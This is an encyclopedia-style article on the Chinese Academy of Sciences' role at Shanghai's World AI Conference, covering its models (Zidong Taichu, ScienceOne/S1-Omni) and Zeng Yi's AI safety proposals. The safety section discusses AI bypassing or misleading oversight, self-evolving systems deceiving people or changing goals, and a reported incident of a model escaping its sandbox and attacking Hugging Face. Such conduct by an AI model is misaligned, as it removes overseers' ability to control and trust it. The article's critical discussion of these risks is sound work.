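# The Chinese Academy of Sciences at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

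## The Academy, the conference and the Academy's formal role

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai, is China's main public gathering on artificial intelligence. It includes speeches by political leaders, forums held by researchers and companies, and a large trade exhibition. Since 2024 its name has also included a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (the Academy, or CAS), China's national research organisation, was an official co-sponsor of the first conference in 2018 and was still listed as one in 2025. It also runs forums and launches AI models at the event, and sends speakers.

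### Institutes and academicians

Some of the people who appear at WAIC under the Academy's name are its employees, while others hold an honorary title from the Academy and may work anywhere in China.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences consists of a research network, a learned society and a system of higher education, according to its Academic Divisions (CASAD, 2024). The research network has more than 100 institutes, according to the Academy's *Who We Are*. The Academy operates two universities, including the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), and supports a third jointly with the Shanghai government. The learned society had 888 members in July 2026, plus 169 foreign members.

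The institutes are ordinary employers, with directors and laboratories. The Institute of Automation in Beijing (CASIA) does much of the Academy's work on AI. Regional branches supervise the institutes. The Shanghai branch supervises those in Shanghai, Zhejiang and Fujian and arranges cooperation with local governments, according to its *Brief Introduction*. At the end of 2016, only 58 of the branch's more than 10,000 regular staff were academicians.

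Academicians are the elected members of the learned society. CASAD's *Members* describes membership as a lifelong title that the State confers, with elections every two years. Candidates come from universities as well as research institutes, and professors who are elected remain at their universities. The title "Academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences" therefore indicates a person's standing in Chinese science but does not identify their employer.

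The best-known academician at WAIC who works outside the Academy is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. On 18 July 2026 he chaired WAIC Academic, a new research conference inside WAIC, which accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, according to China Daily's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026). Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAICA 2026 calls for papers from AI researchers worldwide* (2026) lists the hosts as the WAIC organising committee, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Computer Federation. It does not list the Academy, so Yao's role does not make the conference an Academy activity.

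Peng Huisheng is a similar case. China Daily's *WAIC holds AI for science forum* (2026) identified him as both a Fudan University professor and an academician. At the forum, held that same Saturday, he argued that scientific AI "cannot remain merely a tool". The forum also unveiled a weather-satellite project that draws on Fudan's forecasting model.

Zeng Dajun and Zeng Yi, by contrast, both work for the Academy, at its Institute of Automation. Zeng Dajun is a deputy director there. He appears on a guest list from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) with that title and as a professor, but not as an academician. Zeng Yi is the institute's most prominent voice on AI ethics and safety. When either man presents the institute's work, he is presenting the Academy's own research, which isn't the case when Yao chairs a conference. But an opinion either man gives in a talk is not automatically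 the Academy's position.

Some people are both, such as Chen Lidong, on the same guest list, who is an academician and a professor at the Academy's Shanghai Institute of Ceramics. The organisers sometimes get the titles wrong. WAICA's bilingual page *The Inaugural WAIC Academic Conference* (2026) lists the computer scientist Sun Ninghui as an academician of the Academy of Sciences in English and of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in Chinese. These are separate bodies, each with its own academicians.

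### The conference

The first WAIC ran from 17 to 19 September 2018, and more than 200 companies took part. The 2020 edition was a "cloud summit" that drew more than 250 million online views, according to China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025). In 2021 the organisers combined forums, exhibitions, competitions and demonstrations in one programme for the first time, and the format has stayed roughly the same since.

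According to the organisers' own report (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2021), that edition had four tiers: the opening and closing ceremonies; two plenary sessions, one on industrial development and one on the scientific frontier; 11 themed forums; and about 100 further forums on topics from health to data markets. Recent editions have also had a main forum straight after the opening. An outside institution has most room to set its own agenda in the forums, because each has its own host and programme.

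The exhibition is mostly commercial, featuring robots, chips and language models. The conference also awards prizes, the highest of which is the SAIL Award, with a shortlist of 30 projects in 2026.

The exhibition grew from 324 exhibitors on 40,000 square metres in 2021 to more than 800 companies on 70,000 square metres in 2025. For the edition of 17 to 20 July 2026, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026) announced more than 140 forums, over 1,100 companies and more than 3,000 exhibits, on over 100,000 square metres. Science and Technology Daily's *Embodied AI, Homegrown Chips Take Center Stage at WAIC 2026* (2026) gave the same company and exhibit totals after the opening. It was probably repeating the organisers' round numbers rather than reporting a separate count, but nobody seems to dispute the scale.

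The event's political rank has also risen. At the 2018 opening, Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, read out a letter from President Xi Jinping. Li returned as premier in 2024, the year the conference took its present double name and issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Wang (2025) reported in *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* that Li came back in 2025 to give the keynote. He spoke about using AI for global development and, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), warned that countries urgently needed to agree on how to weigh development against security risks. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, a 13-point document on international cooperation, came out the same day.

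Xi gave the keynote himself in 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). It was his first time attending in person (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026). The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general also attended (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026), and governments signed the agreement founding a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

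Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, regards the speech as one of Xi's most significant public interventions on AI. She notes in *Forum* that outsiders had previously seen only summaries of his fuller remarks on AI. In the same collection, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an event split between two buildings, with leaders and academics speaking in careful language on one side of the street and thousands of visitors looking at humanoid robots on the other. The Academy has a role in both parts, since it co-hosts a diplomatic occasion and also has research to show.

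### What the co-host list means

The Academy has had a formal position since the first conference. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) lists it among that conference's seven co-sponsors. *The Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance Initiated by HIT is Established* (Liu, 2018), an account by a participating university, lists the same seven. Sources for the Academy's position in later years are Shanghai Maritime University's briefing on the 2023 event, *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍* (2023), and the 2025 list that Li (2025) reported from the city government's press conference.

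| Co-host | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | yes | yes | yes |
| Shanghai Municipal Government | yes | yes | yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | yes | yes | yes |
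| Chinese Academy of Engineering | yes | yes | no |
| China Association for Science and Technology | no | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | no | no | yes |
| Ministry of Education | no | no | yes |
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission | no | no | yes |

The Academy probably co-hosted in every year between the three lists, though the lists can't prove it. It was already a co-host when WAIC was mainly about industry and research, before the conference took on a diplomatic role. The Foreign Ministry was absent from the 2018 and 2023 lists and appeared in 2025, after the governance meeting had become part of the event. The Academy's place on the lists is therefore weak evidence that it had any special part in the governance work.

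The lists name the co-hosts but don't give their tasks or powers, and most of the visible work belongs to Shanghai. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Division of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2018) includes organising and coordinating WAIC among the division's duties. The commission's director, Zhang Ying, presented the overall arrangements for 2025 to the press, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025). Li reported that the city's top leaders had met repeatedly about the preparations.

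A contractor handles much of the day-to-day running of the conference. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *单一来源采购专家论证意见表* (June 2026), a procurement file, identifies a company in the Donghao Lansheng group as authorised to carry out organising work for the conference. The company's services include official forums, publicity, the digital platform and livestreaming. The university budgeted 405,000 yuan for forum cooperation and publicity that year, and the expert reviewing the purchase concluded that no other supplier could provide the services because they were tied to the conference's official brand and systems.

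As a co-host, the Academy gives the conference the official backing of a national body. Co-hosting does not show that the Academy chooses the keynote speakers, vets the exhibitors or drafts the documents issued at the event. The Academy may have a say in some of these decisions within the organising committee, but the city government is in charge under the public division of labour.

### The AI for Materials Forum

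The Academy's control is much easier to see in a single forum. On the afternoon of 17 July 2026, hours after Xi's speech, it had a four-hour slot in the West Bund convention centre for an event on AI in materials science. The advance programme from the Chinese Academy of Sciences sets out who was responsible, using three roles that are standard at Chinese official events:

- The host (*zhuban*), the body in whose name the event takes place, was the Academy.
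- The organisers (*chengban*), which normally do the practical work, were USTC, the Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Institute of Ceramics and the Academy's Shanghai Branch.
- The guiding body (*zhidao*) was the office of the WAIC organising committee.

The host and all four organisers thus belonged to the Academy, and the conference's own office had only the guiding role. Not every WAIC forum is arranged this way. In 2021 the organising committee's office itself hosted a forum for the presidents of academic associations, and Tongji University organised it (Huang, 2021, *Tongji University organizes the AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents*).

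The materials forum addressed the difficulty of searching an enormous number of possible materials when data on their behaviour are sparse and laboratory tests are expensive. The organisers wanted to discuss how AI could link every stage of the research, from reading the literature and proposing a hypothesis to designing a material, testing it with robots and feeding the results back into the model.

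Zeng Dajun was scheduled to launch ScienceOne 2.0, the new version of the Academy's AI model for scientific research, in a fifteen-minute slot after ten minutes of opening remarks. Xinhua's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026) confirms that the launch took place at WAIC that day but does not name the forum.

Three academicians were to give twenty-minute keynotes. Yang Jinlong, the president of Tongji University, was to speak on a "robotic AI scientist" for designing materials, Gong Xingao of Fudan on how a physicist sees the field, and Chen Lidong on the field's promise and difficulties. Four shorter talks were to follow, including one by the forum's chair, Jiang Jun of USTC, on a robot chemist that uses spectroscopy to guide its experiments, and one by Wang Jun of University College London on models for autonomous discovery. The programme then had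 two ten-minute pitches from a competition, one on designing proteins and one on materials for agriculture, and an hour-long panel with participants from the oil company Sinopec and the manufacturer Shanghai Electric.

Of the 14 listed guests, eight had posts at the Academy's institutes or at USTC. Two of the three keynote speakers had no such post, although both were academicians. The Academy's forum brought together its staff, its honorary members and some industrial partners, and gave its new model a prominent place in the programme.

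A single institute, the Institute of Modern Physics, organised the Academy's second WAIC forum that day, on AI and nuclear energy. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI road map unveiled to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (2026) calls it the first WAIC forum devoted to combining the two. At the forum, the institute released a plan for building AI into ADANES, an Academy-developed nuclear system that would breed fuel, treat spent fuel and generate power. ADANES is subcritical, meaning that its core can't sustain a chain reaction without a particle accelerator.

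Nuclear engineers must be able to account for what a control system will do, but the behaviour of many AI models is hard to explain or predict. He Yuan, a deputy director of the institute, presented the plan as a way to reconcile AI with this requirement by combining data with physics-based models and expert knowledge. The plan covers every stage from design and commissioning to operation and maintenance. It is still a road map, and CiADS, the facility meant to test the ADANES design, is still under construction.

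## The models and data the Academy has presented

The Academy has shown two families of AI models at WAIC. Zidong Taichu, presented in 2021, is a general model for text, images and sound. ScienceOne, launched in 2025 and upgraded in 2026, is for scientific research. In 2026 the Academy also unveiled Aocang, a very large collection of scientific data for training models such as ScienceOne.

### Zidong Taichu

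Zidong Taichu is a multimodal model, which handles several kinds of data. Wang Jinqiao's team at the Institute of Automation launched it in 2021. Xinhua's *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) gives its size as 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and repeats a description of it as the first model of that size to combine text, images and audio. The date of the WAIC presentation, 9 July 2021, comes from aifun.cc, a directory of AI tools that isn't very reliable, but it is plausible because the institute published a paper on the method that month.

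*OPT* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) described a far smaller model than the one in the exhibit. Its central part was the size of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and the team trained it on four graphics processors. The paper is a good guide to Zidong Taichu's design, but its scores are weak evidence of how well the 100-billion-parameter version worked.

OPT has a separate encoder for each kind of data. The text encoder splits a caption into words or word fragments and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. For an image, an object detector picks out between 10 and 100 regions and produces a vector for each, including its position. An existing speech model does the same for short stretches of sound. OPT then joins the three sequences of vectors, T for text, V for vision and A for audio, and passes them through one shared encoder:

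$$M = \text{CrossEncoder}([T; V; A])$$

The result, M, still has one vector for each word, region or stretch of sound, but each vector now reflects everything else in the sequence. The vector for the word "candle" can include information from the part of the picture that shows the candle and from the moment a speaker mentions it.

The training data were 641,716 images, each with a caption and a recording of someone describing the picture. The team trained the model on tasks at three levels:

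- For single tokens, they hid 15% of the words, image regions or audio tokens and trained the model to fill the gaps from what remained.
- For whole kinds of data, they removed the text, image or audio, each with a probability of 0.3, and trained the model to reconstruct the full text or image. This also taught it to work with only one or two kinds of input.
- For whole samples, they swapped in a caption, image or recording from elsewhere and trained the model to detect which of the three still belonged together.

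The second of these tasks lets the model turn one kind of data into another. Given only a caption, the shared encoder produces M from the text, and an image decoder uses M to predict an 8 × 8 grid of codes one at a time. Another network turns the codes into a 64 × 64 pixel picture. A text decoder similarly writes a caption for an image or a transcript of a recording, word by word. OPT couldn't generate sound, which the team left for future work. According to aifun.cc, Zidong Taichu can produce sound from pictures. If that is right, the exhibit had a component that the published model lacked.

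OPT got 31% of words wrong when transcribing the spoken descriptions, against 47% for the best of three rival systems. The comparison favored OPT, which had trained on recordings of the same type when its rivals probably hadn't. The team's other tests are more informative. When the model searched 5,000 images for the one that matched a caption, its first choice was right 42% of the time, and adding the spoken description raised this to 57%. Leaving out the matching task, which teaches the model which inputs belong together, hurt image classification more than leaving out any other training task.

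### Later versions and the SAIL Award

Xu Bo, the institute's director, launched Zidong Taichu 2.0 in Shanghai on 16 June 2023, according to CGTN's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Launches Its Next-generation AI Model* (2023). The launch took place at the 2023 Artificial Intelligence Framework Ecosystem Summit rather than at WAIC, according to MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0*, an account from the makers of the software framework that the model uses.

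Version 2.0 added video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds, sets of points that mark out surfaces in space. Xu said that factories needed a model to process temperature, pressure and liquid levels, and that hospitals needed one to combine test results with scans. The institute had connected the model to MicroNeuro, a brain surgery robot, to interpret visual and tactile data during an operation. It was also working with Peking Union Medical College Hospital on diagnosing rare diseases. Neither account includes benchmark scores.

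There is no good evidence that the Academy launched any later version at WAIC. aifun.cc wrongly lists version 2.0, which came out in 2023, as the winner of the conference's highest award in 2022. The first version may have won that award.

An earlier prize is better documented. On 8 July 2021 Tao Hu, a deputy director of the Academy's Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, won a SAIL ("Super AI Leader") Award for a brain-computer interface, according to *TCCI® Investigator Wins Sail Award at World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2021*, an announcement by the Chen Institute, which had funded the project. A flexible electrode deep in the brain picks up neural signals, and a transmitter carries them to a unit that collects the data and sends it on. The device has a biocompatible coating. Hu's team had tested it in mice, rabbits and monkeys. It could record within 30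 minutes of surgery and follow neural signals for eight months. The announcement calls the device both "non-invasive" and "implanted", but an electrode deep in the brain has to be implanted.

Wang, who also co-wrote the OPT paper, has since commercialised Zidong Taichu. According to Xinhua, a centre at the Institute of Automation does the theoretical research, a separate body called Wuhan AI Research does the engineering, and a company sells the products. Wang heads Wuhan AI Research and chairs the company. By mid-2026 the team was concentrating on robots and on AI for science, the field in which the Academy was already building ScienceOne.

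### ScienceOne

The Academy launched ScienceOne, known in Chinese as Panshi, at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Twelve of the Academy's institutes built it together. They started with a set of Chinese open-source models and added their own models for common types of scientific data, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Unveils the ScienceOne AI Model to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2025).

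At the launch, the Academy emphasised three types of data that ordinary language models handle badly. A waveform is a signal that changes over time, such as the trace of an earthquake. A spectrum gives the strength of a signal at each frequency or energy. A field assigns a value to every point in a space, such as the air pressure around a moving train.

ScienceOne also came with two agents, programs that use the model to carry out a task in several steps. One could search 170 million items of scientific literature and write reviews. The Academy said a literature review that used to take three to five days took 20 minutes with this agent. The other could identify what a research task required and choose from more than 300 computing tools. ScienceOne incorporated outside systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Academy announced state-of-the-art results in five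 disciplines and "excellent results" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but gave no scores.

The Academy launched its next big release, ScienceOne 100, in Beijing on 28 April 2026 rather than at WAIC. It combined the foundation model with eight specialised models for fields from mathematics to aerospace. More than 50 institutes were already using it, and the number of tools had grown to over 2,000, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Unveils AI Model System for Scientific Research* (2026). The system was helping to automate data analysis at the Beijing Spectrometer, a particle detector with 16 years of accumulated data.

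Zeng Dajun told Li (2026), in *China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research*, that the literature assistant was the most popular function. The Academy said the assistant was 90% accurate, compared with about 70% for leading international systems, and attributed the gain to cross-checking and several rounds of validation. It didn't explain how it had measured accuracy, so the gap is hard to interpret.

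### How version 2.0 works

The Academy presented ScienceOne 2.0 at its own materials forum at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Its developers had assembled 8 million reasoning examples covering more than 200 tasks. They had also connected the model to supercomputers that could run simulations in fields such as quantum chemistry and produce new training data, Xinhua reported.

Simulations help because many scientific problems are much easier to solve in one direction than in the other. Software can calculate a molecule's spectrum from its structure, but working out the structure from the spectrum is difficult. Researchers run the easy calculation for thousands of molecules, and a model trained on the results can learn to predict structures from spectra. However, the model also learns any errors in the simulation, and real measurements are messier than simulated ones.

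The same month, *S1-Omni* (Zhao, Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described in detail a model from the ScienceOne team. The model is very likely version 2.0 or its core, because the amount of training data matches and the model's output in a sample conversation identifies it as the Academy's ScienceOne.

S1-Omni's central model has 32 billion parameters and reads text and images. It takes in molecules, crystals and proteins as text in standard notations, and spectra as plotted images. The central model writes out some reasoning and an answer, plus a hidden marker for the type of task. The marker selects a decoder, a smaller network that produces the result in the form scientists need, such as a number, a list of positions on a protein or a set of 3D coordinates. The decoder uses the central model's internal state and, for some tasks, also the original data. The team trained the central model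 first, then froze it and trained each decoder separately.

For the reasoning examples, experts decided what evidence was relevant to each task, and the team removed examples whose reasoning, answer and data didn't agree. An experiment on six properties of materials showed that the way the reasoning was written affected the model's accuracy. The researchers had Alibaba's Qwen3.7 model write reasoning for the training data, either freely or within a fixed structure that required it to pick the three to five most relevant factors. The average error was 17.3 after training on structured reasoning, 20.5 with no reasoning and 34.8 with free-form reasoning, even though the free-form explanations were plausible.

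### From a spectrum to a molecule

One of the paper's examples starts with an infrared spectrum, which records how strongly a substance absorbs infrared light at different frequencies. Each type of chemical bond absorbs at characteristic frequencies, which chemists give as wavenumbers (cm⁻¹), so the peaks are clues to the structure. The model's written reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Strong absorption between 2850 and 2970 indicates carbon–hydrogen bonds of the type found in saturated compounds, which have no double bonds between carbon atoms.
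2. Weak peaks just above 3000 could come from a carbon–carbon double bond, but such a bond should also produce a peak between 1600 and 1680, and there isn't one. A strained ring of three carbon atoms fits better.
3. A sharp peak near 2260 indicates a triple bond. The spectrum lacks the peak near 3300 that would be expected from a carbon–carbon triple bond at the end of a chain, so a nitrile (carbon bound to nitrogen) is more likely.
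4. There is no strong peak near 1700 and no broad one between 3300 and 3500, which argues against several common groups containing oxygen or nitrogen.

The decoder then generated a complete three-dimensional molecule with a nitrile group and a three-carbon ring.

The team tested this ability on 10,000 small molecules, giving the model three simulated spectra for each. It recovered the exact structure 45.7% of the time, compared with 40.6% for DiffSpectra, a specialist system. More than half of its answers were still wrong in some respect, so a chemist would have to check any structure it proposed. In another example, the model ruled out a carbonyl group (carbon double-bonded to oxygen) and proposed a hydrocarbon, but the true molecule contained oxygen.

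The written reasoning is also a poor guide to how the system reached its final answer. For numerical properties, the decoder uses an internal state that forms before the model writes any reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues found that this gave better predictions. The text and the decoder can also disagree. In an example about a DNA-binding protein, the text ends with a list of 15 binding positions and the decoder gives 12, but only three positions appear in both lists. The explanations may still help a researcher think about a problem.

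### Benchmark results

The team compared S1-Omni with specialist scientific models and with two general models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives selected results from Zhao and colleagues. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task and measure | S1-Omni | Best specialist | Better general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule from spectra (exact matches) | 45.7% | 40.6% | 4% (100 samples) |
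| Drug risk to heart rhythm (ROC-AUC) | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.562 |
| Where antibodies bind (F1) | 0.546 | 0.379 | 0.209 |
| Where proteins bind DNA (F1) | 0.466 | 0.585 | 0.194 |
| Protein structure (TM-score) | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.318 |
| Stability of a crystal (ROC-AUC) | 0.623 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

F1 and the TM-score run from 0 to 1. For ROC-AUC, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

S1-Omni beat the better general model on 40 of 48 chemical and material properties. The comparison somewhat favoured S1-Omni, which had purpose-built decoders, while the general models had to write their answers as text, without scientific tools. S1-Omni beat specialist models on only 8 properties. It did better on image editing, beating specialist models on four of five tasks, including marking organs and tumours on medical scans.

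The model was launched at a materials forum, but materials were its weakest area. At least one specialist model did better on all 12 material properties. The authors suggest that the design of specialist models better accounts for how atoms repeat in a crystal.

It's also unclear how much the shared central model contributes. For protein structure, the team tested an existing decoder called SimpleFold with and without input from the central model. The average score was practically the same, at 0.8291 with that input and 0.8288 without it. The case for a shared model is stronger in the spectrum task, where it improved on a good specialist model. For now, S1-Omni's main attraction is probably that one system can do many jobs reasonably well. A laboratory that cares about a single property would usually be better off with a specialist model.

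### The Aocang corpus

On the day of the ScienceOne 2.0 launch, the Academy's National Science Library unveiled the Aocang S&T Corpus at WAIC. The library had developed the corpus with nearly 100 research institutions and named it after the largest state granary of the Qin dynasty. Scientific data are spread across many institutions and formats, and often only a specialist can interpret them. The corpus is meant to solve this problem.

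Aocang cleans, organises and then enriches raw material before turning it into training data, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Qian Li, a deputy director of the library, said this helps models learn how scientific concepts relate to each other, whereas raw text might teach them only to recognise word patterns. The system can process formulas, spectra and waveforms as well as papers.

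Aocang draws on more than 320 petabytes of scientific data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), along with 150 million papers, 120 million patents and 5 million books. The target for the first phase is 68 petabytes of research data and 36 billion records, arranged in 2,883 collections. The 320-petabyte figure seems to be the total data available, and the 68-petabyte figure the amount the project intends to integrate first. If so, the first phase would cover about a fifth of the data.

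Aocang improved ScienceOne's reasoning in early tests, though the library gave no figures. Developers are also integrating the corpus into commercial models, including ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and a medical model from Ant Group. This may become its most important use, since these companies have far more users than ScienceOne does. Qwen models, in turn, generated reasoning text for ScienceOne's experiments and served as the starting point for its image generator. The library plans to combine public access with paid services.

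### Open weights and safety information

The ScienceOne team has released S1-Omni's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can download the model, run it and repeat the benchmarks. The team has also published the code and 10,000 of the 8 million training records. A related model for scientific images is available on the same terms.

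The launch announcements for Zidong Taichu, ScienceOne and Aocang contained no safety evaluations. aifun.cc reports that Zidong Taichu completed the registration China requires for generative AI services offered to the public, but gives no test results. ScienceOne's *S1-Omni-Image* gives the clearest warning, telling users to have experts review the image model's output in high-stakes medical or scientific settings and not to use it directly for diagnosis, experiments or decisions.

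Zhao and colleagues are open about S1-Omni's errors, which include invented facts about proteins and garbled labels in diagrams. They report no tests of whether someone could misuse the model, for example to look for toxic compounds. Such tests would be reasonable because S1-Omni predicts toxicity, including lethal doses. The added danger is probably small, as specialist models remain better at most of the chemical predictions. But they acknowledge that scientific training weakened some of the original model's general abilities, and they don't report whether it affected how often the model refuses harmful requests. Because the weights are public, the Academy can't monitor how people use the model or recall downloaded copies.

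## What the Academy's researchers have said about AI safety

Most of what is known about the Academy's part in WAIC's safety discussions concerns one researcher, Zeng Yi, and one forum, held on 5 July 2024.

Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation, where he works on brain-inspired AI and directs a research centre on AI ethics and governance. He also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Beijing-AISI says a city bureau supervises it, so its work isn't necessarily the Academy's. However, several of its researchers also belong to Zeng's laboratory at the Institute of Automation. Beijing-AISI appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

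Zeng is best known abroad for his work with the United Nations. He served on its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, and warned the Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In 2023 he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that ranked this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The 2024 forum

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, hosted the 2024 event, the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. The forum covered safety research, testing, guidance for policymakers and international governance. According to Concordia AI (2024), a panel of researchers in the first part agreed that existing methods could not ensure that AI models were safe.

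In the last part, Zeng explained why AI needs red lines, meaning agreed limits on what systems may do, and why systems that change themselves make safety harder. He called for a "harmonious symbiosis" in which people and AI adapt to each other, and introduced the Chinese AI Safety Network. In the panel discussion, he proposed a central UN office for AI. Concordia AI's account covers each point in a sentence at most, so Zeng's papers, slides and essays are a better guide to what he meant.

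### Four red lines

Zeng, Guan and colleagues give the fullest account of the red lines in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They measure a disaster by how many people it affects, how badly it harms them and how long recovery takes, and they call a risk existential when all three are at their maximum. They consider only disasters that AI causes directly, which excludes, for example, a country launching a nuclear strike because it fears a rival's progress in AI.

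In their model, a disaster starts with a trigger, which may come from inside the AI system or from outside. The system then fails and begins to cause harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. Red lines should therefore screen out dangerous triggers, let people react quickly to a failure, and put obstacles between the failure and a catastrophe. The authors propose four:

1. AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight.
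2. AI must not help anyone carry out mass actions, such as surveillance or manipulation of a population, without consent.
3. AI must not change the operating rules of essential systems, such as power grids, finance or the internet, unless human operators authorise it.
4. AI must not independently develop technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or have no clear benefit for it.

Under the third rule, an AI system could distribute electricity according to criteria that people had set, but it couldn't rewrite the criteria.

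Zeng and colleagues were responding to five red lines for AI that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These prohibit AI systems from replicating or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators. Zeng and colleagues found the list "somewhat ad hoc" and argued that a theory of how disasters happen would make red lines easier to justify and update. Their own four red lines cover the earlier five and add mass actions.

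The drawback is that their lines are vaguer. It is much easier to test whether a model copies itself to another computer than whether a technology has a clear benefit for humanity. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to define such a benefit, as well as what counts as a "critical decision" and when a society has consented to a mass action. They also note that an AI system could gain undue influence through social media while following all the formal rules of the internet. For enforcement, they recommend learning from nuclear safety and biosafety, but they don't specify who would inspect developers or what would happen after a violation.

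The first line is also very strict, because it prohibits the *capability* to mislead overseers and not just the act. Many current models would probably violate it. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, an incident that Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This seems to cross the first line and probably the third. A rule against the act would have applied only once the attack was under way, which is a reason to prefer Zeng's stricter wording if anyone can reliably test for the capability.

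### Systems that change themselves

Testing is less useful if the system later changes. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, an undated set of slides by Zeng, lists three long-term dangers of AI that can evolve by itself. It might learn to exploit human limitations to reach its goal, it might change the goal, or it might come to cheat or destroy people without their noticing. The slides cover much the same ground as the 2024 talk.

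The slides contain no example of a system doing any of these things. The closest is work from Zeng's own group, in which an evolutionary process searches for better circuits in a brain-inspired neural network. That is far from an AI system choosing new goals, but it does show that Zeng is researching an early form of the self-evolving AI he warns about.

Others at WAIC shared the worry. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, who later wrote a paper with Zeng, told the 2024 forum that he was concerned about AI replicating and improving itself. A year later, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had recently briefed the Communist Party's Politburo, spoke in the main forum. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he argued that AI could develop beyond what people can predict or control once it is in charge of its own training.

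### Harmonious symbiosis and co-alignment

Zeng does not think red lines will be enough. They rest on distrust of advanced AI, and he wants to combine them with an effort to make AI a trustworthy partner. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea most fully.

Developers often train models on human judgements of which answers are better. A well-known problem is that people can't give good feedback on work they no longer understand. A weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one instead, but the stronger system might deceive its supervisor or lose any incentive to keep learning from it. The researchers propose three ways to deal with this.

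The first is better oversight from outside. Automated tests would look for situations in which a model's values differ from people's, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, would help find the cause. Developers would correct the problem and repeat the process as the model and society changed. People would still make the final decision.

The second is to give AI moral motives of its own. The authors argue that morality in mammals grew out of care for offspring and then spread to kin and larger groups. They want AI to develop in a similar order. A system would first learn to perceive itself and the effects of its actions, then to distinguish itself from others and infer what they think and feel, and finally to care about their well-being. Developers would have to start while they could still control the AI, much as parents teach a child.

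The third and most unusual is that people would change too. The authors expect a superintelligence to ask for rights such as privacy and dignity, and see no reason it would keep to conventional human values. They have therefore drafted principles for both sides. People would respect an AI's privacy, AI would ensure safety and act altruistically, and each would respect the other's autonomy. Zeng suggests in his slides that people will find this harder than AI will, because human minds evolve much more slowly.

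The paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments. It cites two earlier studies in which agents with simple forms of empathy put others' interests ahead of their own, and describes the results as initial. If such behaviour disappeared in more capable systems, or when they believed nobody was watching, that would count heavily against the second part of the plan. The authors also want outside oversight because they recognise that an AI system that understands people well can use that understanding to manipulate them.

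A harder problem is knowing whether co-alignment has worked. In ordinary alignment, human values are the standard, however difficult they are to specify. If human and AI values are both supposed to change, a persuasive AI system could convince people to adopt its values, and the result would look like success. Leaving the final decision to people doesn't solve this if the AI has shaped what they want. The paper cites research on tracking moral progress, but co-alignment would need a way to tell progress from manipulation.

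The plan is also hard to reconcile with the red lines. The authors want some limits to be inviolable, yet they also want AI to rebuild its own safety boundaries as human values evolve, and they don't explain which boundaries it may change. They do acknowledge that even a good effort by people offers no guarantee, and that "failure on one side will lead to the overall failure". The proposals for outside oversight are fairly conventional and could be useful even if artificial empathy never works.

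### A network in China and an office at the UN

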